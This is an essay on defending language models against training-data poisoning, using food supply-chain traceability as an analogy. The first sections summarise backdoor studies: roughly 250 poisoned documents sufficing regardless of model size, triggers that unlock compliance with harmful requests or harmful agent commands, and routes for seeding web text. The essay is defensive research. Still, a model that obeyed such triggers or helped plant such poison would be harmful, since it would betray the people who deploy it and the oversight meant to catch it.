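# Tracing where training data came from as a defence against dataset poisoning

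## What is dataset poisoning, and what could tracing the data do about it?

Dataset poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that an AI model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Language models are vulnerable to it because their developers collect text from sources they do not control, in quantities too large for anyone to read. Food manufacturers have a similar problem. They buy ingredients from firms that bought them from other firms, they cannot test every sack, and they sometimes learn that a batch was bad only when customers fall ill. The food industry therefore keeps records of who supplied each batch and who received it, as the law partly requires. Whether similar records could protect training data depends a good deal on how much poisoned data an attacker needs, because that determines what the records would have to identify.

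### Training, triggers and backdoors

A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set the parameters in stages. In the pretraining stage, the model works through an enormous amount of text, most of it copied from the public web, and at each point predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens a little more likely. This procedure doesn't distinguish honest text from dishonest text, so a passage written to mislead the model changes the parameters just as an encyclopaedia article does.

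Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses much smaller sets of examples, such as questions paired with good answers or harmful requests paired with refusals. It turns a model that predicts web text into an assistant.

An attacker can aim at either stage. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the practice in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The experimenters digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, and the trained network then misread signs that carried the sticker. The sticker was a trigger, a signal the attacker chooses in advance. The misreading was a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains the trigger. In a language model the trigger is usually a word or phrase. A developer who tests such a model on ordinary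 inputs sees nothing wrong, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker supplies tainted examples and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Records about data are relevant to data poisoning, but someone who downloads a sabotaged model would need a separate record of how its maker trained it.

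### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until recently, researchers usually described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. For example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.1% in their 2024 work on pretraining. On that view, large models are fairly safe because they train on more text, so an attacker has to poison more text to reach the same percentage. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

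Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about twenty tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset, which gave 24 combinations. They ran each combination with three random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a training run), making 72 models in all.

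The planted behaviour was crude, with the model meant to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had the model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and is high for gibberish. A gap of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

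With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a gap above 200, but with 100, no model acquired a working backdoor. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens in the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter model. The poison was more than twenty times as dilute in the larger model, yet it worked about as well. Similarly, in the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the study, the gap jumps once a model has trained on somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, whatever its size and however much clean text it has processed.

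To test whether the result was specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and very little on the share. When many poisoned examples were in the same training batch, however, the attack needed more of them to succeed.

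The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor was more worrying. Here the researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, in which case it should comply. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the result. In a parallel test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor, success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 alike. The team fitted a curve to the Llama results:

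$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{b}}$

Here $S$ is the success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $b$ the number of poisoned examples. Taken at face value, the formula implies that an attacker needs between three and four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same points, so it is safer to treat the curve as a description of their data than as a general law.

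Further training on clean data weakens backdoors. In the Pythia runs, the German backdoor faded slowly as pretraining continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training that targeted the bad behaviour worked faster. German questions with English answers, used as a stand-in for safety training, almost eliminated the Pythia backdoor, and about 100 such examples cut the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These targeted tests favoured the defender because the corrective examples matched the planted behaviour exactly, and a real developer would not know what the attacker had planted.

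The pretraining result therefore covers gibberish and language switching in models that were far smaller than today's leading ones and did not go through realistic safety training afterwards. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### What later experiments add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent, a model that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when a prompt contained a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or around half a million documents, the largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind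 of trigger and on 10.5% with another. The later clean training did not remove the backdoor, and general benchmarks did not reveal it, since the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones.

With 250 documents, however, Hu and colleagues' attack failed at all three model sizes. With 2,500, the best result was success on 1.4% of prompts. So the figure of 250 should not be applied beyond the simple behaviours it came from, though it is less clear what should replace it. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither a fixed number of documents nor a fixed share of the training data predicts these rates, and because each comes from a single run, chance may account for much of the variation.

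The evidence is clearer for fine-tuning. Across 161 runs, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

The damage from some kinds of poisoning does depend on the poisoned share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage, with no trigger, and measured how much worse a poisoned model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. An attacker who wants to degrade a model generally therefore needs a lot of poisoned data, and even a simple purchasing record would show if that much came from one supplier. But the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a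 backdoor would go unnoticed in almost any delivery.

An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but getting them into the training data is harder, and Anthropic considers this the attacker's main constraint. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many pages an attacker who posts on other people's websites would need to target. Most pages accept no outside content, and developers' filters discard most of what remains, so getting 250 documents through would take attempts on roughly 100,000 to a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

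Graf and colleagues also found that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. The preference they planted for one company over its rival kept about 40% of its strength at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that bigger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, and nobody has yet reconciled the results.

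### What it means to trace data

If access is the bottleneck, it makes sense to ask who put what into the dataset. Answering that takes provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and how it has been handled since. Traceability is the ability to follow an item back to its sources and forward to everyone who received it. In practice, firms trace items by the lot, a batch that they identify, record and, if necessary, withdraw as one unit. A lot record gives the lot's origin, treatment, date, destination and the people responsible.

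Under the food industry's basic rule, called one-step-up, one-step-down, each firm records only its immediate supplier and its immediate customer. Suppose data firms followed the same rule. Firm A copies posts from a gardening forum and sells them to firm B as lot A-17. Firm B removes duplicates, mixes A-17 with another supplier's lot and sells the result to firm C as lot B-4. Firm C trains a model on it. Firm A records that it sold A-17 to B. Firm B records that it bought A-17 and sold B-4. Firm C records that it bought B-4 from B, and may never have heard of A.

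No firm has a record of the whole chain, but the firms can rebuild it by asking one another. If C finds something suspicious in B-4, it can trace the data back by asking B, which looks up which lots went into the mixture and asks A about them. If A learns that spammers had overrun the forum, it can trace the data forward by warning B, which warns C and every other buyer of B-4.

The scheme can fail in the middle of the chain. B could keep perfect lists of its suppliers and customers but not record that A-17 went into B-4, and then the trail would end at B. The chain also starts at A, the first firm, so it leaves out the people who wrote the forum posts.

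### What tracing might accomplish

Records of this kind could serve a developer in three ways, and they differ a great deal in what else they require.

One use of tracing is to keep bad sources out before training starts. C could refuse any lot without a complete record, or any lot from a supplier it has reason to distrust. Hu and colleagues argue for treating the provenance of pretraining text as part of an agent's security. They also point out that poison makes up so little of the data that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Refusing suppliers has the same weakness, because a lot of a million documents from a respectable firm would pass even if 250 of them were bad.

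Another use of tracing is to find the source after harm has come to light. The records show which supplier a document came from, but not which document caused a model's behaviour. Somebody first has to discover the backdoor and then work out which training examples caused it, using data attribution, a set of methods for estimating which examples lie behind a given behaviour. Whether the records then identify the culprit depends largely on how the attacker worked. They point to one source if all 250 documents came through a single supplier, but to 250 separate sources if the documents came from comments on unrelated websites.

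Anthropic points out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, while the defender can examine both the data and the trained model afterwards, with whatever methods exist by then. This favours keeping records, because a developer can only use that advantage if they can still establish what the model trained on.

The remaining use of tracing is to withdraw poisoned data. Deleting a poisoned lot protects the next model but not one that has already been trained on it. The developer has to train that model again without the lot, or attempt unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Tracing forward may be more valuable at this stage than tracing back, because the same lot could have gone to a dozen other developers who don't know anything is wrong with it. The larger the lot, the more good text is removed with the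 bad.

### Unchanged, of known origin, harmless

People who call data "trusted" or "verified" can mean three different things. They may mean that the data is unchanged, which they usually show with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. If B publishes the hash of lot B-4, and C computes the same hash from the file it received, then C has the file that B published. They may mean that the data came from a named source, which C can support with B's signed lot record and, one step further up, with A's. Or they may mean that the data is harmless.

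The last claim does not follow from the other two, even when both are true. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not whether the file was already poisoned. An accurate record of origin identifies the supplier, who may be dishonest or may have been deceived. All 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues could have had correct hashes and accurate sources, and the models would still have learned the backdoor.

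Somebody has to examine the contents of a lot to support a claim that it is harmless. In food, a supplier can send a certificate of analysis, which gives the test results for a lot. A data supplier could similarly report that it had searched a lot for poison, or had trained a trial model on it, and found nothing odd. But a lot can pass such a test and still do harm, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed with an experiment on the open model Qwen3-8B.

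Researchers instructed one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed these lists with 100,000 similar ones that the model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture responded in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Adding data that was clean by any ordinary standard had made the backdoor appear.

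Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so nothing ties the German habit to the name rather than the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the habit, so adding them makes the name the distinguishing feature. They tested small models on data built for the purpose, almost entirely in fine-tuning, so it remains open how often this would happen in a real training run. Still, the result rules out certifying a dataset as harmless once and for all, since whether it is harmless can depend on which other datasets the buyer mixes it with.

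A tag or template that marks text as coming from one source could itself serve as a trigger, so they propose removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources. If they are right, a lot record should be stored alongside the data in a separate file that the model never trains on.

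## How does food tracing work, and how complete are its records?

The United States and the European Union both wrote the one-step-up, one-step-down rule into law in 2002. The American version came from the Bioterrorism Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, partly because it feared that someone might deliberately contaminate food. The records describe ordinary deliveries, though. When government inspectors later tried to trace forty products through them, they succeeded with five.

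### What the one-step rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food apart from meat and poultry, turned the Act into detailed rules in 2004. *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009) lists what a firm must record in an appendix. The report is by the Office of Inspector General, which audits the FDA's parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). For each delivery it receives, a firm must record the supplier's name and contact details, the date, the quantity, the packaging, who transported it and a description of the food. The description must be specific, such as "romaine lettuce" rather than "lettuce". For goods it sends out, the firm records the same facts, but names the recipient instead of the supplier.

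The rules are weaker on lots. Manufacturers, processors and packers have to record a lot number only if one exists, and warehouses, wholesalers and shops don't have to record one at all. A firm must also keep whatever information is "reasonably available" to identify the source of each ingredient in each finished lot. This information would connect lot A-17 to lot B-4 in the earlier example of data firms, but the wording gives a firm a good deal of discretion over what to keep.

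Firms have 24 hours to produce their records when the FDA asks for them. At the time of the inspector general's report, however, the FDA could ask only if it reasonably believed that a food posed a serious threat to health, so it could not check the quality of the records at other times. Farms were exempt from the rules, and so were shops with ten or fewer full-time employees.

Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, requires food businesses to be able to identify who supplied them with food, animal feed, food-producing animals or ingredients, and which businesses they supplied. They must also have a system for giving this information to the authorities on demand. Article 18 covers farms, which the American rules left out. But it doesn't expressly require a business to record which incoming lot went into which outgoing product, so a trail could end at a business that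 complied with the rule.

### Breadth, depth and precision

Much of the food industry's record-keeping has little to do with either law. For *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, Golan, Krissoff and colleagues (2004) visited packing plants, slaughterhouses, mills and warehouses to see what firms tracked. They found that American firms trace goods mainly because it is profitable. Good records lower distribution costs, make recalls smaller, and let a firm charge more for qualities that customers can't see, such as how a coffee grower treats workers.

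The economists also argued that complete traceability is impossible. Beef alone involves hundreds of inputs and processes, and no system could track all of them closely enough for every purpose. They proposed judging a tracing system by how well its breadth, depth and precision suit its purpose.

Breadth is the number of facts a tracing system records. Depth is how far along the supply chain it reaches, which depends largely on which facts matter. A coffee firm needs records only as far back as the processing plant to support a "decaffeinated" label, but back to the plantation for a "shade-grown" label and back to the seed to show that the coffee is not genetically engineered. Precision is how small a unit the system can single out, and how reliably. A system that tracks individual cows is more precise than one that tracks whole feedlots. Precision also depends on the error rate the firm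 will accept, such as how many genetically engineered kernels it tolerates in a shipment of conventional corn.

For safety purposes, a firm may need records only back to the last point where someone made the food safe or verified that it was. Golan and colleagues give the example of a chemical dip that removes every pathogen from incoming produce, which would leave a firm little to gain from knowing which farm sent contaminated lettuce. Tracing is most useful where no cheap test or treatment exists, which is roughly the case for a developer with 250 poisoned documents somewhere in its training data.

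Whether American grain records count as complete depends on the measure. The USDA Economic Research Service called virtually all American grain traceable from production to consumption, but the records mostly go back only to the grain elevator, a storage site that receives the harvest of many farms and monitors its quality. The economists considered this efficient because tracing each load to its field would cost more than it saved. They acknowledged that the public might benefit more from precise records than the firms that pay for them, in which case firms would keep too few precise records. Records that end at the elevator are of little use for finding one contaminated farm.

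### Forty products

The inspector general's staff tested the American system by trying to trace food back to the farm or the border. They bought ten kinds of food, including milk, eggs, flour, tomatoes, juice and bottled water, in each of four metropolitan areas (New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Washington, DC). They described each item to the shop that had sold it and asked where the shop had got it. They then asked the supplier the same question, and so on up the chain, contacting 220 businesses in all. They counted an item as traced only if every business that had handled it could supply information about that specific item or its lot, and if no more than ten farms had contributed to the lot.

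The investigators traced five of the forty products through every stage: three cartons of eggs, a pot of yoghurt and a bottle of water. The eggs were easy to trace because the supply chain had only a farm and a shop. The yoghurt was harder because it had passed through four businesses supplied by four farms.

For 31 other items, the staff could identify only the businesses that had probably handled them. For example, a warehouse operator would know only that the item had come in one of several deliveries over a certain period. The resulting list could include businesses that had never handled the item and omit some that had.

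The last four items were a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and another bottle of water. In each of these chains at least one business gave no information about its sources. A produce distributor had bought tomatoes from various vendors and kept no record of the purchases. An ice manufacturer had gone out of business soon after the staff bought its ice.

The staff also checked 118 of the businesses against the record rules, and 70 of them (59%) fell short. A missing phone number was enough to fail, and only six businesses provided nothing at all, so 59% sounds worse than it is. The records were weaker for tracing products forward to recipients, which a recall depends on, than for tracing them back to sources. One in five businesses lacked some of the required details about its sources, while 47 of the 90 that had to record recipients lacked some of the details about them. Most businesses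 had a single source for the product in question, and some managers could name it from memory, but most had several customers.

Of the 104 managers who answered a question about the FDA's requirements, 26 had never heard of them. Half the managers in shops didn't know of them, compared with 13% of those in processing, packing and manufacturing.

The test's forty items were too few to represent the American food supply, as the HHS Office of Inspector General acknowledged. The staff also could not verify that a business had named all its suppliers and customers, so they took its word, and a dishonest firm with tidy paperwork would have passed.

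### Why the trails broke

The inspector general found four causes, only one of which involved breaking the law. Of the 38 processors, packers and manufacturers interviewed, two printed lot numbers on their products but didn't record them. Two others didn't use lot numbers, including an ice manufacturer that didn't divide its output into batches. Both complied with the rules, which required companies to record a lot number only if one existed.

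The second cause was more widespread. Thirty of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage firms kept no lot information, and neither did any of the 21 shops, because the law didn't require it. Even if a manufacturer kept perfect batch records, an investigator could lose track of the batch at the first warehouse.

The third problem was labelling. Six of the forty items carried no lot information when the staff bought them. Three were loose tomatoes, and the others were a package of tomatoes, a bag of lettuce and a bag of ice. For several items, the packer had put the lot number only on the shipping case, so it was lost when the shop unpacked the goods.

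The fourth cause was mixing, which better record-keeping would do less to fix. Of the 37 businesses in the test that received raw food directly from farms, 15 mixed produce from more than ten farms, and nearly half of those 15 mixed produce from 100 or more. For one bag of flour, the storage firm didn't know which farms had supplied the wheat, so it had to name every farm that had delivered wheat during the previous harvest season. The inspector general, Daniel Levinson, told a congressional subcommittee that one batch of flour in the test contained wheat from more than 100 farms, and that the FDA would have to contact all of them if the flour made people ill.

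Mixing does as much harm when contamination is traced forward from a farm. Once grain from many farms is in one silo, nobody can withdraw less than the whole silo. A manager at a grain storage firm estimated that contaminated grain from a single farm would put millions of bags of flour at risk.

The FDA has since held the tabletop exercises that Congress ordered, in which producers, distributors, retailers and technology firms work through an imagined case. Katherine Vierk, who leads the agency's tracing work, told a public meeting held by the FDA (2026) in June that it had completed the exercises and published a report the week before. Such exercises can show whether firms know what to do, but the earlier test was closer to what an investigator faces in a real outbreak, because it started from goods that inspectors had picked off a shelf without warning.

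### What the Food Traceability Rule adds

In 2011 Congress told the FDA to require better records for risky foods, and in November 2022 the agency issued the Food Traceability Rule. The rule applies to a list of foods that includes leafy greens, fresh tomatoes, eggs, many cheeses and much seafood.

The FDA's guide *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* lists seven points in a food's journey at which a firm must make a record. These "critical tracking events" are harvesting, cooling, first packing, landing seafood, shipping, receiving and transformation, which includes processing, repacking, relabelling and mixing. The facts a firm must record are called "key data elements". They vary with the event, but most records include the product, quantity, place and date.

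The main addition is the traceability lot code. The firm that first packs a food assigns the code, and every later firm must record it and pass it on unchanged. A firm may assign a new code only in a few circumstances, chiefly when it transforms the food. A code has to be unique only within the records of the firm that assigned it, so two packers might both use "P-31". Firms therefore pass on the code together with the location of the firm that assigned it.

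A bag of shredded lettuce shows how this works. The names and codes here are invented, and the entries are simplified.

| What happens | Event | Main entries in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hill Farm cuts the lettuce | Harvesting | 200 crates of iceberg lettuce, field 7, 2 June, recipient |
| A packing house chills it | Cooling | 200 crates, Hill Farm, place and date of cooling |
| The packing house puts it in cartons | First packing | Farm, field, harvest and cooling details; new code P-31; 200 cartons, 3 June |
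| The packing house sends it to a processor | Shipping, then receiving | P-31, 200 cartons, sender, recipient, dates, packing house as source of the code |
| The processor shreds it with another packer's lettuce | Transformation | Used: 200 cartons of P-31 and 100 of Q-08. Made: 600 cases of bagged lettuce, new code S-77, 5 June |
| The processor sends it to a distribution centre | Shipping, then receiving | S-77, 600 cases, sender, recipient, dates, processor as source of the code |
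| The distribution centre supplies a shop | Shipping, then receiving | S-77, 10 cases, sender, recipient, dates, processor as source of the code |
| The shop sells a bag to a customer | None | No record required |

Suppose people who ate this lettuce fall ill. Under the one-step rule, investigators ask the shop, which names the distribution centre. The centre does not have to keep lot numbers, so it may only be able to list deliveries from several processors. Under the new rule, the shop's record contains S-77 and the processor's location, so investigators can go straight to the processor. Its transformation record shows that S-77 came from P-31 and Q-08, and investigators can use the packers' records to trace these to the fields. The rule also requires growers to keep a farm map with the coordinates of each field.

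Investigators can also use the same records to trace food forwards. If Hill Farm's irrigation water turns out to be contaminated, they can trace P-31 to S-77 and then to everyone who bought S-77.

The rule keeps the 24-hour deadline, though the FDA can agree to a longer one. In an outbreak, most firms must also supply the relevant data as a sortable spreadsheet, so investigators don't have to search through paper invoices. Each firm must have a written plan explaining how it keeps records and assigns codes.

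For the foods it covers, the rule removes most of the first two of the inspector general's four causes, because processors have to create lot codes and distributors and shops have to keep them. But it covers a narrow range of foods. Of the ten kinds in the 2009 test, the list includes eggs, tomatoes and leafy vegetables but not flour, milk, juice or ice. The rule also makes firms record which lots they mixed, which identifies the possible sources of a product but doesn't reduce their number. S-77 still leads to two packers, and if the processor had mixed lots from a hundred packers, it would lead to all of them.

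### Why nobody has to comply yet

The rule was to take effect on 20 January 2026. The FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress then barred it from enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. In *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement* (2026), written to invite comments, the FDA explains that many firms said they needed more time. Even the few that were nearly ready were worried, partly because they would rely on accurate data from partners who weren't ready. A distribution centre can't pass on a lot code its supplier never sent, and it will pass on any wrong code it receives.

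Lots also get mixed in distribution centres. Pallets sometimes arrive with several lots on them, and more lots mix when workers put cases into pick slots, the shelf positions from which they assemble orders. Some centres told the FDA that they would have to scan every case to know which lot went to which shop, which could be prohibitively expensive. When a worker opens a case to send out single items, the lot code usually stays on the box.

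The industry has therefore asked for permission to be less precise. One proposal would let a centre record a range of lot codes that a shipment might reasonably contain. Another would let it infer the codes from its stock system, which records when each lot arrived and the order in which workers should pick them. In the FDA's example, the centre would report ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7 and add that lots 4 and 8 might also be present. The FDA has asked how wide such a range could be and whether it should be allowed to include lots from more than one source. The second question matters more for tracing back, because a range that includes lots from three packers would leave investigators with three firms to visit instead of one.

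Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, thinks concessions of this kind would remove the essential part of the rule. Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, calls the lot code the only element that shortens a traceback and dismisses the rest as paperwork. The 2009 test mostly supports this view, since in 31 of the 40 chains the inspectors could find likely handlers but couldn't follow the item. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Marler wants Congress to drop the instruction to look for flexibility then. Beach (2026), in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*, reports that the FDA is also planning to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million.

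### A traceback that reached the farm

Investigators can still succeed without the new records, as they did in the summer of 2026 with an outbreak of *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea. The known cases began on 13 May. By mid-July, according to the CDC's *Shredded iceberg lettuce served at Taco Bell locations is source of cyclosporiasis* (2026), more than 1,644 people in five states had been infected and 94 had gone to hospital. (The CDC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the US public health agency.)

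The investigation started with interviews, because investigators had to know which food to trace before any supplier's records could help. Many of the patients had eaten at the restaurant chain Taco Bell. Michigan officials looked into 190 exposures there and found that 90% of the people had eaten iceberg lettuce, according to *Iceberg lettuce served at Taco Bell in 5 states linked to Cyclospora* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. For a poisoned model, data attribution would have to identify which training data to trace, as these interviews did for food.

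The FDA then traced the lettuce back through the supply chain, and on 16 July it announced that a supplier in Mexico was a source of the contamination. The next day Taylor Farms de Mexico withdrew its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. Its parent company said that the FDA's evidence pointed to a single independent farm with less than 1% of the US iceberg supply (Food Safety Magazine, 2026). Tracing forward, the company listed 25 products under eight brand codes and said it had shipped potentially contaminated goods to 27 states (Fortune, 2026). Either caution or a gap in the records could explain why the withdrawal covered a whole region's lettuce when suspicion fell on one farm.

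Inspectors then went to Mexico to take samples. The Outbreak Database's *2026 Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Infections Associated with Lettuce* (2026) records two positive results, one from a wastewater tank at the processing plant and one from a drainage ditch at a grower that the traceback had identified. These results supported the trace, although the FDA could not establish how the lettuce became contaminated.

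The announcement came about nine weeks after the first known illness. Some of that time was unavoidable, since people had to fall ill, see a doctor, receive a diagnosis and remember what they had eaten. Marler, a lawyer whose firm represents many of the patients, says that the traceback alone took weeks. He blames much of the delay on records between packer and restaurant that probably lacked a matching lot code. This is his inference, but the inspector general found the same kind of gap in 2009.

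The delay limited what the recall could achieve. Most of the patients health officials added to the count in late August had fallen ill before the recall of 17 July, according to the FDA (2026). By then the best-by dates had passed (CDC, *Investigation Update*, 2026), and most of the lettuce that had made people sick was probably long gone from the shelves.

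## How did food fraud get past the records?

In the inspector general's test of forty products, the trails broke without any sign of fraud. Fraud is a harder test of a record system, because fraudsters know what paperwork the next buyer will ask for and can supply it. In four well-known cases, traders sold horse as beef, someone added a lead compound to cinnamon, milk suppliers used an industrial chemical to hide added water, and a farmer sold ordinary grain as organic.

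These fraudsters wanted money, so they had to keep selling large amounts, and they gained nothing by making people ill. A data poisoner intends harm, and one with 250 documents may need to get past the checks only once. The food cases are therefore good evidence about how false records get through a supply chain, but weaker evidence about how soon anyone would notice.

### Horsemeat sold as beef

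Irish officials discovered the horsemeat by testing burgers. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland surveyed meat products to check whether they contained what their labels claimed (FSAI, 2013). It extracted DNA from each product and copied chosen pieces many times, a technique that can detect very small amounts of horse, pig or cattle. Ten of the 27 beefburger products contained horse DNA, and none of those ten mentioned horse on the label. Nine contained very little, according to Food Law News' *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013). In the tenth, a Tesco burger, horse made up about 29% of the meat.

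Three weeks later, on 5 February 2013, Comigel, a French maker of frozen meals, told fraud investigators that it had found horsemeat in its beef dishes. *Point d'étape sur l'enquête* (2013), a progress report from France's Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances, sets out how the meat had reached Comigel from abattoirs in Romania. Draap Trading, a company in Cyprus, sold it to Spanghero, a meat firm in the south of France, and subcontracted the order to a Dutch trader called Windmeijer. Spanghero then sold it to Comigel. The meat itself took a simpler route, from Romania to a Dutch cold store, then to Spanghero's warehouse and on to Tavola, Comigel's factory in Luxembourg.

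The investigators found irregular or replaced labels at several points along this route. The clearest discrepancy was at Spanghero, where they seized invoices on which Draap had described the meat as horse. Spanghero had sold the same meat as beef. Under the one-step rule, Spanghero held records of buying horse and selling beef, while Comigel held only a record of buying beef. The conflicting records were therefore both in Spanghero's files, and Spanghero had no reason to report them.

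The people involved later blamed each other. In Reuters' coverage of the Paris trial, a lawyer for Johannes Fasen, the Dutch trader who ran Draap, said that Spanghero had ordered horse, paid the price of horse and sold it as beef for €1.50 a kilo more (Jarry and Lough, 2019). On 500 tonnes, that would come to €750,000. A lawyer for Jacques Poujol, Spanghero's former director, said that Poujol had not known he was buying horse.

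The court convicted both men, along with two associates. According to The Brussels Times' *Horsemeat scandal former Spanghero boss sentenced to six months in jail*, the judges found that they shared the single aim of making Tavola buy horse at the price of beef. Fasen and Poujol each received two years in prison, with 18 months of Poujol's sentence suspended. So Draap's invoices could be accurate and still form part of a fraud, because the customer being deceived never saw them. A firm under suspicion also usually holds its own records, and the court found Poujol and a Spanghero colleague guilty of tampering with evidence.

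Once investigators knew there was horse in the meals, however, they could trace it through the sales records, because the traders had lied about what the meat was but had left a usable record of who sold it to whom. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 530*, France's minister for consumer affairs, Benoît Hamon, said investigators had taken less than 48 hours to trace the meat to a Romanian abattoir and identify the traders in between. They could also trace it forward to the products it went into. The Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances counted more than 750 tonnes, of which over 500 had gone to the Luxembourg factory and into some 4.5 million products. Spanghero had put the rest into sausages and ready meals under its own brand, which it recalled.

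The French government drew a similar conclusion. In a written answer (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 37249*), it said that firms' tracing procedures had made it possible to withdraw or relabel the products. It conceded that tracing worked better for beef on its way to the manufacturer than for what the manufacturer did with it afterwards. According to the Associated Press (2013), Hamon also thought that Comigel should have noticed the problem itself. The agency reported that the scandal had by then spread to 28 companies in 13 countries.

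A separate group in London mixed horse with beef. Meat Management's *Manufacturer convicted of adding horsemeat to UK food chain* reports that a trading company, FlexiFoods, had horse from Ireland and beef from Poland delivered to Andronicos Sideras's premises in north London. Sideras combined them and used false labels and paperwork to describe the mixture as pure beef. An article archived by News Sniffer reports that the Irish burger factory Silvercrest bought some of its meat from a trader, Martin McAdam, who had bought it from FlexiFoods. McAdam and Silvercrest's owner, ABP, both said they had not known they were handling horse. If that is true, they could have recorded their suppliers perfectly and still passed on a false description.

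This fraud came to light partly by luck. An environmental health officer visited a meat plant in Newry, Northern Ireland, after a tip-off that it was using undeclared beef hearts. The Food Standards Agency, Britain's food regulator, dates the discovery of the crime to an officer's visit to a manufacturer in the town. The evidence that followed was mostly physical. According to Irish Farmers Journal's *Jail for two men convicted in horsemeat scandal in UK*, police sorted through 12 tonnes of meat by hand and found identification microchips from horses. Investigators also found Sideras's fingerprints on labels on a shipment that was about 30% horse. Sideras was jailed for four and a half years and the owner of FlexiFoods for three and a half.

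When a fraudster's records are poor as well as false, genuine goods get recalled too. Willy Selten, a Dutch meat trader, went to prison for selling 300 tonnes of horse as beef with forged invoices and labels, according to an abstract in FARNHUB, a database on food authenticity. Dutch officials had found horse DNA in 35 of 167 samples from his supplies. Selten blamed bad bookkeeping for the whole affair. The Grocer reports that his records were so bad that they led to a recall of 50,000 tonnes of meat across Europe, more than 160 times the amount in his conviction.

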